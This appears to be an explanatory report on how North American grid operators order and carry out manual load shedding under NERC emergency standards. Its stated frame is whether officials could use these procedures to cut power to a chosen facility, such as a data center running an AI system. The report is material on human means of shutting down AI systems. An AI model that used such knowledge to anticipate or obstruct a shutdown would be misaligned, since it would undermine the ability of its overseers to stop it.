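# Manual load shedding under NERC emergency standards: who orders it, who carries it out, and whether it could cut off a chosen facility

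## What is manual load shedding, and why do grid operators use it?

In manual load shedding, human operators deliberately disconnect electricity customers to keep a power grid stable. "Load" means electricity demand, or the customers and equipment that draw it, and most people know the practice as rolling blackouts. Its largest use in the United States came in February 2021, when extreme cold disabled power plants in Texas and neighboring states. At the worst points, grid operators had ordered off a combined 23,418 megawatts (MW) of demand, about what 23 large nuclear reactors produce. That figure comes from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the joint inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the two bodies responsible for the country's grid reliability rules. More than 4.5 million people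 in Texas lost power, some of them because the storm had damaged their local lines.

Operators in a handful of control rooms can lawfully turn off the power to millions of people, using equipment already in place. Could officials use the same procedure to switch off one facility, such as a data center running an AI system they had decided to stop? The answer depends partly on the law and partly on how the grid is wired, both of which were shaped by a physical problem.

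### Frequency and collapse

The grid carries alternating current, which repeatedly reverses direction. In the United States it completes 60 full cycles a second, a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). The large generators in gas, coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants all spin in step, and their speed sets this frequency. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, illustrates them as wheels joined by chains.

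Power lines store almost no energy, so power plants must supply as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When customers use more than the plants supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up and the frequency rises. FERC and NERC compare frequency to a patient's pulse, a single number that shows whether the system is healthy.

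Denholm and colleagues give an example in which thirty 1,000 MW generators serve 30,000 MW of demand and one of them fails. Customers' equipment still draws 30,000 MW, so each of the 29 remaining generators supplies about 34 MW from the energy of its own rotation, on top of the 1,000 MW from its fuel. The generators can do this only for seconds. Engineers call this stored energy "inertia" and measure it in gigawatt-seconds. One gigawatt-second is the energy that 1,000 MW delivers in one second.

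How fast the frequency starts to fall depends on the size of the shortfall and on how much rotational energy the grid has stored:

initial rate of change = f₀ × shortfall ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, 60 Hz. The 2 appears because the energy of a spinning body rises with the square of its speed, so a machine that loses 1 percent of its energy loses only about half a percent of its speed. For a shortfall of 1,000 MW on a grid storing 200 gigawatt-seconds (200,000 megawatt-seconds), the frequency falls at 60 × 1,000 ÷ 400,000, or 0.15 Hz per second, before anything else on the grid responds. If nothing responded and the rate held, the frequency would reach 59.3 Hz in a little under five seconds.

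A drop of 0.7 Hz would bring the frequency to 59.3 Hz, where relays in Texas begin cutting customers off automatically. Inertia in Texas can fall well below 200 gigawatt-seconds. *Inertia* (2018), a white paper last revised in December 2024 by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, reports yearly minimums from 109 to 152 gigawatt-seconds. ERCOT treats 100 as the floor for safe operation and plans for the sudden loss of its two largest units, which total 2,805 MW. If both units were lost at that floor, the formula shows that the frequency would start to fall at about 0.84 Hz per second and reach 59.3 Hz in less than a second, too fast for a person to react.

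Usually nobody has to intervene, because most large generators have governors, controls that sense a falling frequency and open a valve to let in more steam, gas or water. In the simulation by Denholm and colleagues, governors start to raise output about half a second after the failure and halt the decline after roughly three seconds, with the frequency still above 59.6 Hz. Customers don't notice. But a governor can raise output only if its plant is running below maximum. In a long shortage, when every available plant is already at full output, the grid has no spare generation to offset another breakdown.

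Manual load shedding is mainly for this situation. FERC and NERC list it, along with starting more plants, among the slower controls operators can use to restore their reserves. An operator may therefore cut off customers while the frequency still looks normal, because the grid has no margin left for the next failure.

If operators wait too long to shed load, a power shortage can black out the whole grid. Running a turbine well below its design speed can damage it, so generators have relays, devices that measure frequency and open a circuit breaker when it stays too low for too long. Each plant that disconnects deepens the shortage, which lowers the frequency further and causes more plants to disconnect. In February 2021, ERCOT's operators at one point had nine minutes to stop about 17,000 MW of generation from disconnecting in this way.

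A total blackout is also hard to undo. Most power plants need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Operators have to begin with the few "black start" units that can start alone, then reconnect plants and customers block by block, keeping supply equal to demand at each step. Full restoration can take days or weeks. Leaving some customers without power for a few hours is a reasonable way to avoid this, so engineers accept load shedding even though they dislike it.

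A power shortage is the most common reason for manual shedding, but operators also use it to relieve an overloaded transmission line, when the grid has enough power overall but one part cannot carry the flow. FERC and NERC note that operators then have to disconnect customers in the specific location where doing so will relieve the line. Location therefore sometimes determines who loses power, but for electrical reasons. According to Midwest Reliability Organization's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability (Part 2)*, an article by three working grid managers, operators spread the cuts for a shortage over a whole area and usually rotate them, while cuts for an overload involve fewer companies and stay local.

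### Manual shedding, automatic shedding and voluntary cuts

Automatic load shedding does a similar job without a human decision at the time. In underfrequency load shedding (UFLS), relays on selected circuits measure the grid's frequency and open the breakers without warning when it falls below a set level. Denholm and colleagues put the first level at 59.3 Hz for Texas and 59.5 Hz for most of the rest of the country. If the first cut does not stop the fall, relays disconnect further groups of circuits at lower settings. Undervoltage load shedding (UVLS) responds to low voltage instead.

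In manual load shedding, a person works out how many megawatts to cut and orders other people to cut them. This takes minutes, so it is too slow to stop a frequency drop that lasts seconds, but it lets people use their judgment at the time. Engineers choose the circuits and settings for automatic shedding well in advance, and the relays respond only to frequency, so an official could not use them to cut off a particular building at short notice. Anyone trying to use emergency load shedding for another purpose would have to go through the manual procedure.

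Operators try not to use circuits with automatic relays for manual load shedding. If they disconnect those circuits to meet a slow shortage, the circuits offer no protection if a large plant later fails and the frequency drops within seconds. The purpose clause of NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, the standard that governs the relays, describes them as "last resort system preservation measures". After the 2021 outages, FERC and NERC recommended that utilities use separate circuits for manual shedding and manually disconnect those with automatic relays only when no others remain. This leaves fewer circuits for rotating outages.

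Both kinds of shedding cut firm load, the demand that a utility has committed to serve at all times except in an emergency. Other customers have agreed in advance to be interrupted. ERCOT, for example, pays certain large industrial users to stand ready to disconnect from the grid, using relays that trip at 59.7 Hz or above and act in about 0.4 seconds. This works much like automatic load shedding, except that these customers volunteered, chose equipment they could spare, and are paid.

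Public appeals are weaker still. A grid operator or governor asks people to turn down the heating or delay the laundry, but nobody's power is cut, and the operator has to guess how many people will comply.

Grid operators generally use these voluntary measures before they cut firm load. The three levels of NERC's Energy Emergency Alert (EEA) reflect that order. At level 1 all available generation is in use, at level 2 load management is under way, and at level 3 interruption of firm load is imminent or has begun. The Midwest Reliability Organization calls manual shedding a last resort that no operator "takes lightly".

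### The organizations that run the grid

Many organizations run the American grid. NERC divides the work into functions, and each organization registers for the ones it performs. Four of these functions matter most for load shedding.

The reliability coordinator has the highest authority. It monitors a whole region, declares energy emergencies and can direct the other operators to act. One example is Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which covers all or part of 14 states from Texas to Montana. A balancing authority keeps supply and demand equal in its area from moment to moment, as ERCOT does for about 90 percent of the electricity demand in Texas. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines of a smaller area in real time, as City Utilities of Springfield, a municipal utility in Missouri, does for its own system. A distribution provider, such as CenterPoint Energy in Houston, is the utility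 whose lower-voltage lines reach the customer's meter.

One organization can hold several of these roles. ERCOT is both the balancing authority and the reliability coordinator for its grid, and it shares the duties of transmission operator with the Texas utilities that own the lines. SPP is also both a balancing authority and a reliability coordinator, as is its neighbor, the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which works across 15 states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. When one of these three decides to shed load, it does not need permission from a separate coordinator.

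Regional operators of this type own neither power plants nor transmission lines, so they have to ask others to do the switching. According to the Midwest Reliability Organization, the reliability coordinator or balancing authority calculates the total megawatts to cut, divides it among the utilities by percentages fixed beforehand, and sends each its share as an Operating Instruction, a formal command that the recipient must confirm. In a general shortage, then, the utility normally receives an amount to cut, and it chooses which streets and buildings lose power.

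### NERC, FERC and the law behind the standards

FERC is an independent federal agency that regulates the interstate transmission of electricity. NERC is a nonprofit corporation that writes rules carrying federal penalties, although the statute creating its role states that it is not a department or agency of the United States government.

Until 2005, the industry's reliability rules were largely voluntary. That year, two years after the Northeast blackout of August 2003, Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section, FERC certifies one organization to develop reliability standards, and it chose NERC. NERC drafts a standard and files it with FERC, which may approve it if it finds the standard "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". FERC can also send a draft back or order NERC to propose a standard on a particular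 subject. Once approved, a standard binds every user, owner and operator of the bulk-power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the generation needed to keep it reliable. According to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, six regional bodies audit compliance under NERC's supervision. NERC can fine violators, subject to FERC's review, and FERC can also impose penalties itself. One approved standard, EOP-011, requires operators to have emergency plans that include manual load shedding.

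Section 215 excludes "facilities used in the local distribution of electric energy" from its definition of the bulk-power system, although much load shedding happens on those facilities. It also leaves states free to act on the safety and reliability of service within their borders, as long as they don't contradict a federal standard. It does not apply to Alaska or Hawaii.

NERC's standards do apply in Texas, though this often causes confusion. ERCOT's grid lies wholly inside the state and is not synchronized with neighboring grids, so most of FERC's economic powers do not apply there. FERC lists sections 203, 205 and 206 of the Federal Power Act, which cover mergers and rates, as not applying to transmission that occurs entirely within ERCOT. The Public Utility Commission of Texas regulates the wholesale market there instead. But section 215 applies more widely. FERC's *Reliability Primer*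 (2024) notes that it covers many organizations outside most of the agency's economic regulation, such as municipal utilities and rural cooperatives, and it covers ERCOT too. Texas RE, the regional body that enforces the standards there, requires every owner, operator and user of the bulk-power system in the ERCOT region to register with NERC and comply. ERCOT has acknowledged this duty since at least 2010. Its *Approval of Delegation Agreement* (2010), a paper on the creation of Texas RE, described ERCOT as an entity that "must comply with applicable NERC Reliability Standards".

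## What do the NERC standards require, and who may give the order?

NERC's emergency standard, EOP-011, requires grid operators to have plans for shedding load but does not authorize anyone to order it. TOP-001 gives that power to balancing authorities and transmission operators, and IRO-001 gives it to reliability coordinators. COM-002 governs how operators give and confirm spoken orders. The last digit in a full title such as EOP-011-4 is the version number.

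### The emergency plans

NERC's *EOP-011-4* has eight requirements, numbered R1 to R8. Under R1, each transmission operator must keep a plan for emergencies in its area and carry it out when one occurs. The plan has to state who activates it and cover the milder remedies, such as calling back lines and power plants from maintenance, rerouting power through the network, and asking for generators to change their output. Part 1.2.5 then deals with load shedding, in five provisions:

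- 1.2.5.1: Operators must be able to carry out manual shedding fast enough to deal with the emergency.
- 1.2.5.2: The circuits set aside for manual shedding should overlap as little as possible with circuits that serve critical loads essential to the grid's reliability.
- 1.2.5.3: They should also overlap as little as possible with circuits that have automatic relays.
- 1.2.5.4: Operators should use circuits with automatic relays for manual shedding only when system conditions warrant it.
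- 1.2.5.5: The plan must identify and prioritize the natural gas facilities that are essential to the grid's reliability.

In these provisions, "critical" loads are those that keep the grid itself running, such as a compressor on a pipeline that feeds a power plant. A hospital does not qualify on that ground, so its protection comes from state rules or the utility's own policy. Even critical loads are not fully protected, because a plan only has to minimize the overlap between the circuits it designates for shedding and the circuits that serve those loads.

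Each operator also decides which gas facilities count as essential. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024) calls this a "flexible approach" and notes NERC's suggestion that utilities could send criteria to gas companies, which would then identify their own critical sites.

The balancing authority's plan under R2 is mostly about finding enough energy. It covers fuel supplies at power plants, appeals to the public, cuts in the utilities' own energy use, and customers who have agreed to interruptions. It also covers the balancing authority's requests to government agencies to start their own energy-saving programs, but R2 contains no procedure for an agency to direct the balancing authority.

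In extreme cold, Part 2.2.8 requires the balancing authority to exclude critical gas facilities from programs that pay customers to disconnect, so that the facilities don't lose power when power plants need their gas. It addresses a problem found in Texas, where some gas facilities had signed up for such programs. Part 2.2.9 requires the plan to provide for load shedding by transmission operators, in line with their own plans under R1.

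The reliability coordinator reviews both kinds of plan within 30 days of receiving them (R3). It checks whether they are compatible and whether together they put the wider grid at risk. For example, two neighboring plans might both rely on the same spare generator. The operators must fix any risk the coordinator identifies and resubmit the plan by the coordinator's deadline (R4). R3 does not require the coordinator to judge whether an operator has chosen the right customers to cut off.

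Version 3 of the standard applied only to transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators, although distribution providers do much of the switching. Version 4 also covers the companies whose help a transmission operator needs with load shedding. Under R7, the transmission operator must identify and notify these companies each year. They can be distribution providers, transmission line owners, or small utilities that NERC registers only because they have underfrequency relays. Under R8, each notified company must have its own load shedding plan, with provisions matching the five in R1, and must give it to the transmission operator for review.

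### From EOP-003 to EOP-011-4

The duty to plan for manual load shedding is much older than EOP-011. NERC's *EOP-003-2 — Load Shedding Plans* (2010) required transmission operators or balancing authorities to have such plans and be able to carry them out "in a timeframe adequate for responding to the emergency". Part 1.2.5.1 of EOP-011 uses nearly the same phrase, and NERC has never specified a number of minutes.

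By 2014 NERC had eight standards on emergencies. On December 29 of that year it asked FERC to approve the first version of EOP-011 to streamline them, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC Proposes to Streamline Emergency Operation Rules with New Reliability Standard* (2015). EOP-011-1 replaced EOP-003, except for some provisions on undervoltage shedding, which NERC moved to PRC-010. This first version was in force when ERCOT shed load in February 2021.

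Three revisions followed within about two and a half years, all concerning cold weather. Version 2, prompted by a freeze in 2018, required power plant owners to prepare their plants for the cold. FERC approved it in August 2021. Version 3 moved the plant owners' duties to a new standard, EOP-012, and FERC approved both in February 2023. NERC filed version 4 on October 30, 2023, to carry out recommendations from the inquiry into the Texas outages. Nobody protested or commented, and FERC approved it on February 15, 2024.

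FERC postponed its decision on the start date of EOP-011-4 because it did not want to retire version 2, which included duties for power plants, before the corrected EOP-012 was ready to replace those duties. In June 2024, FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standard EOP-012-2 and Directing Modification* (2024) accepted NERC's proposed date and retired version 2, along with version 3, which had never taken effect. NERC had proposed that EOP-011-4 start on the first day of the first calendar quarter at least six months after its approval, which was October 1, 2024.

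Companies have a further 30 months, until April 1, 2027, to comply with some of the most important parts, so as of early December 2026 those parts do not yet bind anyone. These parts include Part 1.2.5 of the transmission operator's plan and Parts 2.2.8 and 2.2.9 of the balancing authority's. FERC said the extra time was for complying with the revised provisions on automatic shedding and critical gas facilities, because electric and gas companies would have to work out together which sites were critical. It "strongly" encouraged companies that could comply sooner to do so.

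A distribution provider must comply with R8 by April 1, 2027, or 30 months after its transmission operator first notifies it, whichever is later. Transmission operators had to send the first notices by October 1, 2024, so a provider notified on that day must have its plan ready by April 1, 2027. A provider first notified a year later has until April 2028. Ontario also uses NERC's standards and follows the same timetable, according to *Ontario Enforcement Dates*, a requirement-by-requirement list from IESO, the province's grid operator.

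Version 4 of EOP-011 appears to be the latest. Participants in a stakeholder process at PJM, the largest grid operator in the eastern United States, were still circulating it on June 30, 2026. Texas RE's list of NERC projects open for comment that August included a revision of EOP-012 for Canada but no revision of EOP-011.

### The three alert levels

A transmission operator or balancing authority that has an emergency must notify its reliability coordinator. The coordinator then has 30 minutes to notify the other operators in its area and neighboring coordinators (R5). If a balancing authority faces an actual or potential energy emergency, the coordinator must also declare an Energy Emergency Alert (R6). NERC's proposal for the first EOP-011 defined an energy emergency as a condition in which a company has "exhausted all other resource options" and can no longer meet its customers' expected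 demand.

Attachment 1 of EOP-011-4 defines three levels of energy emergency alert. Only a reliability coordinator may declare an alert, either on its own initiative or at a balancing authority's request. ERCOT is both a reliability coordinator and a balancing authority, so it declares its own alerts.

At level 1, the balancing authority has committed all its generation and is worried about keeping its contingency reserves, the spare capacity it holds against the sudden loss of a large plant. It has already stopped its non-firm power sales to other areas, which it had a right to interrupt. At level 2, it can no longer supply all the energy its customers are expected to need and has put its emergency plan into effect, but it still has the minimum reserves. It must update the coordinator at least every hour, and the coordinator helps it look for power elsewhere and for transmission limits that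 could be eased.

At level 3, the stage for cutting firm load, it cannot maintain even those reserves. Before requesting this level, it must have brought online every generator that can start in time and called on the customers who agreed to reduce their use, within the terms of their contracts. The hourly updates continue, and the coordinator considers whether lines can safely carry more than their usual limits.

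The coordinator may declare whichever of these levels the situation calls for without going through the lower ones first. It needs this freedom because a grid can lose several large plants in a few minutes. The rule about exhausting other resources applies to a balancing authority's request for level 3 and does not prevent the coordinator from declaring level 3 on its own initiative.

The main purpose of an alert is to give every operator the same information about the shortage, so that neighbors with spare power can offer it. TOP-001 and IRO-001 do not require an alert of any level before an order to shed load, and a cut to relieve an overloaded line may come without one.

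### Who may give the order

NERC's *TOP-001-6* requires each transmission operator and each balancing authority to maintain the reliability of its area "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". *IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017) places a similar duty on the reliability coordinator for its wider area. The two standards require others to obey instructions from only these three kinds of organization.

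An Operating Instruction is a command from personnel who run the grid in real time "to change or preserve the state, status, output, or input" of a piece of equipment. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, part of a switching manual from a public utility in Washington State, reproduces NERC's full definition, which expressly excludes discussion. Two operators who are only talking through their options for relieving an overloaded line have not issued an Operating Instruction.

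| Who gives the instruction | Who must comply | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability coordinator | Transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators, distribution providers | IRO-001-4, R2 |
| Balancing authority | Transmission operators, generator operators, distribution providers | TOP-001-6, R5 |
| Transmission operator | Balancing authorities, generator operators, distribution providers | TOP-001-6, R3 |

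Balancing authorities and transmission operators must obey each other's instructions, so neither simply outranks the other. The reliability coordinator can settle disagreements between them because both must obey it. A distribution provider must follow instructions from all three.

No governor, regulator or federal agency is in this chain. An official who wanted load cut would have to persuade one of the three operators to give the instruction, or find authority in another law.

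A utility that receives an order to open a breaker cannot refuse it merely because nobody has declared an emergency. The duty to comply applies to "Operating Instructions," which include routine switching. NERC's draft *IRO-001-2 Reliability Coordination* (2010) was narrower. It used the term "Reliability Directive" for a communication requiring action to address an emergency, which NERC defined as an abnormal condition needing immediate action to prevent or limit failures of transmission or generation.

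Operators sometimes have little choice about ordering load shedding. Under TOP-001-6, a transmission operator must check its system at least every 30 minutes and start its plan to correct the problem whenever it finds a limit exceeded. If exceeding a limit could spread failures across a whole region, the operator must return the system within that limit in a fixed time, and must shed load if nothing else will work in time.

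A transmission operator must also help others in its coordinator's area if they ask and it is able to, provided the operator asking has already used its own comparable emergency procedures. An operator therefore cannot call on a neighbor to disconnect customers without first disconnecting its own.

The table does not include customers. A data center that only buys electricity has no duty under these standards to obey an Operating Instruction, so the grid operator has to direct the utility that serves it. NERC is now trying to bring the largest data centers under its rules. In March, NERC told FERC (2026) that it should speed up its work, update the criteria for who must register, and write its first standards to include large loads. According to *NERC Computational Load Update*, a presentation by an ERCOT employee (Meier, 2026), FERC ordered NERC on July 16 to file standards on "computational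 loads" by the end of the year, along with changes to its rules of procedure.

The proposal passed its final ballot in October. It would cover computational loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent it to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*), and it will not be binding unless FERC approves it.

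### How operators speak the order

A misheard number could black out the wrong circuits or leave the shortage in place, so NERC's *COM-002-4* (2017) requires a procedure called three-part communication for spoken instructions between two people. Suppose a balancing authority's operator tells a utility to shed 100 MW. The utility's operator repeats the instruction, though not necessarily word for word. The balancing authority's operator then confirms that the repetition is correct, or gives the instruction again if it is wrong. If the utility's operator doesn't answer, or the answer makes no sense, the balancing authority's operator has to try something else.

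Both sides must follow this procedure (FERC, 2015). A reliability coordinator or balancing authority may also give one instruction to many recipients at once, for example on a conference call to every utility in its area. For these "burst" instructions, COM-002-4 requires the issuer to verify only that at least one recipient got the message. FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards*, the rule that approved COM-002-4, also lists training and a yearly assessment of how well operators follow the protocols.

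Operators use the same communication protocols in normal conditions and in emergencies, but NERC enforces them differently. In normal conditions, a company must assess its operators' performance, give them feedback and correct mistakes. During an emergency, each failure to complete the exchange can itself be a violation. The operator does not have to say that an instruction is for an emergency, according to NERC's *COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols Rationale and Technical Justification*.

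After cutting load, the utility reports how many megawatts it shed, so that the coordinator or balancing authority can add up the reports and compare the total with the amount it ordered. Utilities in the area of the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO) rehearse the procedure in regular drills and on simulators so that they can respond fast, according to MRO's *Managing Periods of Bulk Power System Instability*. This training makes misuse harder to notice while it is happening, because operators learn to carry out a load shed order before resolving questions about it.

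### Grounds for refusing, and the records

Under both TOP-001-6 and IRO-001-4, a recipient may refuse an Operating Instruction only if it is physically unable to carry it out, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. A utility could refuse to energize a line while a crew was working on it, or to load a transformer beyond its rating. It could not refuse on the grounds that it thought the shortage was exaggerated, that the cut would be expensive, or that an important customer objected.

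The words "regulatory, or statutory" leave the most room for argument. A utility told to disconnect one named customer, with no apparent reliability problem, might answer that state law obliged it to serve that customer. It might also argue that the command was not a genuine Operating Instruction. But its operator would have to make that case during the call, and being wrong would have serious consequences.

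Whatever the reason, a recipient that cannot comply must tell the issuer. If it relies on a safety rule or a statute, it must be able to produce a copy as evidence. NERC gives the duty to comply a "High" risk rating. In IRO-001-4, NERC classes every failure to obey a reliability coordinator without a valid ground as "Severe", even if the failure is partial or minor. Both ratings help determine the size of any fine.

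The operator who gives the order must also keep evidence, which under TOP-001-6 can include dated logs, time-stamped voice recordings, transcripts and electronic messages. Auditors use it to check whether the operator "acted to maintain the reliability" of its area. Recipients keep similar records to show that they complied, or may sign an attestation if the situation never arose. Snohomish PUD's manual requires staff to record the radio and telephone lines they use for switching.

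TOP-001 requires companies to keep logs and voice recordings for 90 days, or longer if an investigator asks, and other evidence for the current calendar year and the one before. If the last audit was longer ago than that, auditors may ask for other proof that the company has complied since that audit. These records would make it difficult to pass off a deliberate cut to one building as ordinary load shedding, at least if someone investigated promptly. They would not prevent the cut, because nobody outside the control rooms reviews an Operating Instruction before it takes effect.

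### What EOP-011-4 leaves to the utilities

EOP-011-4 sets detailed requirements for plans but contains very little about who should lose power. Once a utility has dealt with the critical loads and the circuits with automatic relays, it may disconnect the remaining customers in any order. The standard does not rank homes against factories or small customers against large ones, and it has no special category for data centers.

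Many utilities aim to move an outage from one group of circuits to the next after a fixed time, but EOP-011-4 does not require rotation. It also does not limit how long one customer may be without power. The standard therefore has no rotation rule to prevent a utility from leaving the same neighborhoods dark for days.

The standards also contain no fairness rule. Section 215 bans unduly discriminatory standards, but FERC applies that test to the standard when NERC submits it. EOP-011-4 does not extend the test to the list of circuits that a utility later draws up, and the reliability coordinator's review under R3 does not include the test either. Any obligation to spread the outages evenly has to come from state regulators, the utility's own tariff or its engineers.

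## Who opens the breakers, and how do they choose the circuits?

In a power shortage, the grid operator decides how many megawatts to cut, and local utilities decide which customers to disconnect. The Public Utility Commission of Texas described this process in detail in *Load Shed Protocols for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) Region* (2022), a report the state legislature requested after the 2021 outages. The report covers the 19 transmission operators that took load shedding orders from ERCOT at the time. There are now about 20. Most are utilities, such as Oncor in Dallas and CenterPoint in Houston, and some also take orders on behalf of smaller utilities.

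### The order

ERCOT's operators monitor physical responsive capability, the running capacity that can respond quickly to a change in frequency. Under ERCOT's *Nodal Operating Guides* (2026), they must declare a level 3 alert when they cannot keep this reserve above 1,500 MW, or when the frequency averages below 59.91 Hz for 25 consecutive minutes. In 2022 the reserve threshold for shedding load was 1,000 MW, so ERCOT can now start shedding load with more reserve left.

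By this stage the operators have already called on customers who are paid to disconnect, and told utilities to reduce demand by slightly lowering the voltage on distribution lines. If that is not enough, they direct all transmission operators to shed firm load in 100 MW blocks. They aim to hold the frequency at or above 59.91 Hz and to recover the 1,500 MW reserve within 30 minutes.

ERCOT gives the order over a telephone hotline that reaches the transmission operators at the same time, and one of them repeats it back. According to ERCOT's *Transmission and Security Desk Operating Procedure* (2026), a control room manual, ERCOT's operator then checks the attendance report if time allows and calls anyone who missed the message. In 2022 one small transmission operator, Lamar County Electric Cooperative, was not on the hotline, and the City of Garland took its calls.

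In an emergency, the number of calls can overwhelm operators, according to *New Market Facing Functionalities*, a presentation by two ERCOT directors (Hartmann and Badri, 2026). ERCOT plans to add a messaging tool in the second quarter of 2027 if a rule change passes. The tool has a template for load shedding orders, and each order will stay highlighted on the utility's screen, with an audible alert, until someone acknowledges it.

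### How ERCOT divides the cut

ERCOT sets each transmission operator's share of the load shedding in advance. The Texas Utilities Code's *Involuntary and Voluntary Load Shedding* requires the shares to be based on past peak demand in each season. For summer and winter, ERCOT finds the 15 minutes when demand on the whole grid was highest and calculates what percentage of that demand each transmission operator was serving. It publishes a separate table for each of the two seasons. The latest summer table took effect on April 1, 2026, according to ERCOT's *Posting of Summer Load Shed Tables* (2026).

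The table below gives the shares of the seven largest transmission operators and one of the smallest. The 2021 figures come from the Public Utility Commission of Texas. The 2025 figures are approximations from an ERCOT analysis, *VECL's effect on Load Shed Tables Study* (Navarro Catalan, 2024). They are based on demand that utilities submitted for planning models, so part of the difference between the columns may come from the method.

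| Transmission operator | Share, 2021 | Approximate share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oncor | 35.47% | 36.06% |
| CenterPoint Energy | 25.89% | 19.54% |
| AEP Texas | 8.41% | 9.01% |
| CPS Energy (San Antonio) | 6.44% | 6.90% |
| Brazos Electric Power Cooperative | 4.85% | 5.81% |
| LCRA Transmission Services | 5.89% | 4.96% |
| Austin Energy | 3.54% | 3.43% |
| Lamar County Electric Cooperative | 0.07% | 0.11% |

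Under the 2025 shares, an order to shed 1,000 MW would require about 361 MW from Oncor, 195 MW from CenterPoint and 1 MW from Lamar County.

These percentages apply only when the whole grid is short of power. ERCOT's operators may also shed firm load to relieve a local overload (ERCOT, *Power Operations Bulletin # 2038*, 2026). However, the Public Utility Commission of Texas notes that load shed in a local emergency does not count toward a transmission operator's share.

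PJM calls the procedure "manual load dump". The current revision of its *Manual 13* (2026), in effect since June 24, also has allocation tables and an attachment on manual load dump capability. Operators in the Midwest use fixed percentages too, so Texas is not unusual in starting from a quantity and a formula.

### Which circuits the utilities leave out

Once a utility knows how much load it must shed, it chooses which feeders to disconnect. A feeder is a distribution circuit that leaves a substation and serves many customers. According to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, ERCOT has neither the information nor the authority to choose feeders. ERCOT's *Using Load Shed to Address Shortages in the Generation Supply* (2024) explains that ERCOT is not involved in designating critical customers and does not know where they are. Texas has since required ERCOT to send curtailment instructions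 to certain very large customers, but through a separate procedure.

Utilities first try to protect feeders that serve critical loads, such as hospitals, police stations and the compressors that keep gas moving to power plants. At many Texas transmission operators, these feeders carry 20 to 30 percent of demand. They can still lose power, however. Utilities in ERCOT's drills said a high percentage of their feeders had at least a few critical customers, which made it hard to meet an order without cutting off some of those customers.

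ERCOT is adding EOP-011-4's provisions on critical loads and gas facilities to its own rules. Its technical advisory committee voted unanimously for the change on July 29, 2026, according to ERCOT's *TAC Report* (2026). The report proposes that the change take effect together with those provisions on April 1, 2027.

Circuits with automatic relays are also off limits at first. At least 25 percent of each transmission operator's load must be on such relays. Some utilities have put relays on more circuits than required, and since December 2021 they have been allowed to shed the surplus by hand during a level 3 alert. If they have no other load left to shed, they may go below 25 percent by shedding circuits whose relays would trip only at the lower frequency settings.

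Shedding load is also difficult in dense downtown areas, where several feeders serve the same buildings at once so that one can fail without causing an outage. Opening a single breaker therefore sheds no load, and shutting down the whole network would black out hospitals, government buildings and communication equipment along with the offices. Some transmission operators have more than 20 percent of their demand on downtown networks or in large industrial plants.

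Those large plants often take power directly from the high-voltage transmission system, so they are not on the feeders that the utility rotates. They make up as much as 10 to 20 percent of demand at the larger transmission operators. Utilities avoid disconnecting them because a sudden loss of power can be dangerous, for example at a refinery. Woodfin (2021) notes in *Existing Involuntary Load Shed Processes*, an ERCOT presentation to state regulators, that the load available for shedding typically does not include these customers.

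This exclusion is customary, and EOP-011-4 does not require it. Connecting at transmission voltage would usually have kept a data center out of the rotation too, even if losing power endangered no one. Ordinary load shedding would therefore have left it running while nearby homes lost power.

Such customers can also increase the burden on everyone else, because their demand counts toward the utility's share. Navarro Catalan examined Golden Spread Electric Cooperative, which expected very rapid growth in large loads. That growth would raise its share from 0.46 percent in 2025 to 3.75 percent in 2028, whereas without it the share would fall to 0.38 percent. If the cooperative did not disconnect its new large customers, its existing members would absorb nearly ten times the cut they would face without the growth. ERCOT has approved a partial remedy. Once it has updated its systems, it will exclude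 customers who register for voluntary early curtailment when it calculates each utility's share.

After all these exclusions, Texas utilities could shed about 31,450 MW on a summer day with 80,000 MW of demand, or 39 percent. On a winter day with 75,000 MW of demand, they could shed 26,323 MW, or 35 percent. The Public Utility Commission of Texas published these figures from a 2021 ERCOT survey. The summer share for individual transmission operators ranged from 27 to 65 percent, so the same percentage cut would be much harder for some than for others.

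### Opening the breakers

Most utilities open the breakers from a control room using supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). This system shows staff the state of distant equipment and lets them operate it without visiting the substation or the customer's building.

The 19 transmission operators in the survey used SCADA in different ways. Eight had software that starts a load shed with a single click. The software calculates the demand on each feeder, selects a mix of feeders and switches them off and on in sequence. At six others, staff chose the feeders and opened the breakers one at a time. Four combined remote control with field crews, and one relied entirely on crews, who have to travel to each breaker.

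These differences affect how fast the state can cut demand. On the 80,000 MW summer day, utilities estimated they could shed about 6,300 MW within five minutes, 17,800 MW within 15 minutes and nearly 31,000 MW within 30 minutes. Part of the delay comes from communication and from tracking the megawatts as each feeder goes off. Each block has to be off within 30 minutes, according to Woodfin, although a block above 1,000 MW may take longer.

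Some breakers belong to a smaller utility that the transmission operator represents. ERCOT's rules require that utility to follow "any reasonable instruction" from the transmission operator to carry out its load shedding obligation. A small utility might be able to use the word "reasonable" to challenge a strange request, such as an order to disconnect one named customer, but the NERC duty to comply with Operating Instructions would still apply if the request was genuine.

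### How rotation works

If ERCOT orders a cut of 1,000 MW and one utility's share is 25 percent, that utility has to cut 250 MW. If each of its feeders carries 10 MW, it has to disconnect 25 of them.

If a utility has 100 eligible feeders, it can divide them into four groups of 25 and disconnect one group at a time. With 30-minute turns, customers in each group lose power for 30 minutes and then have it for 90.

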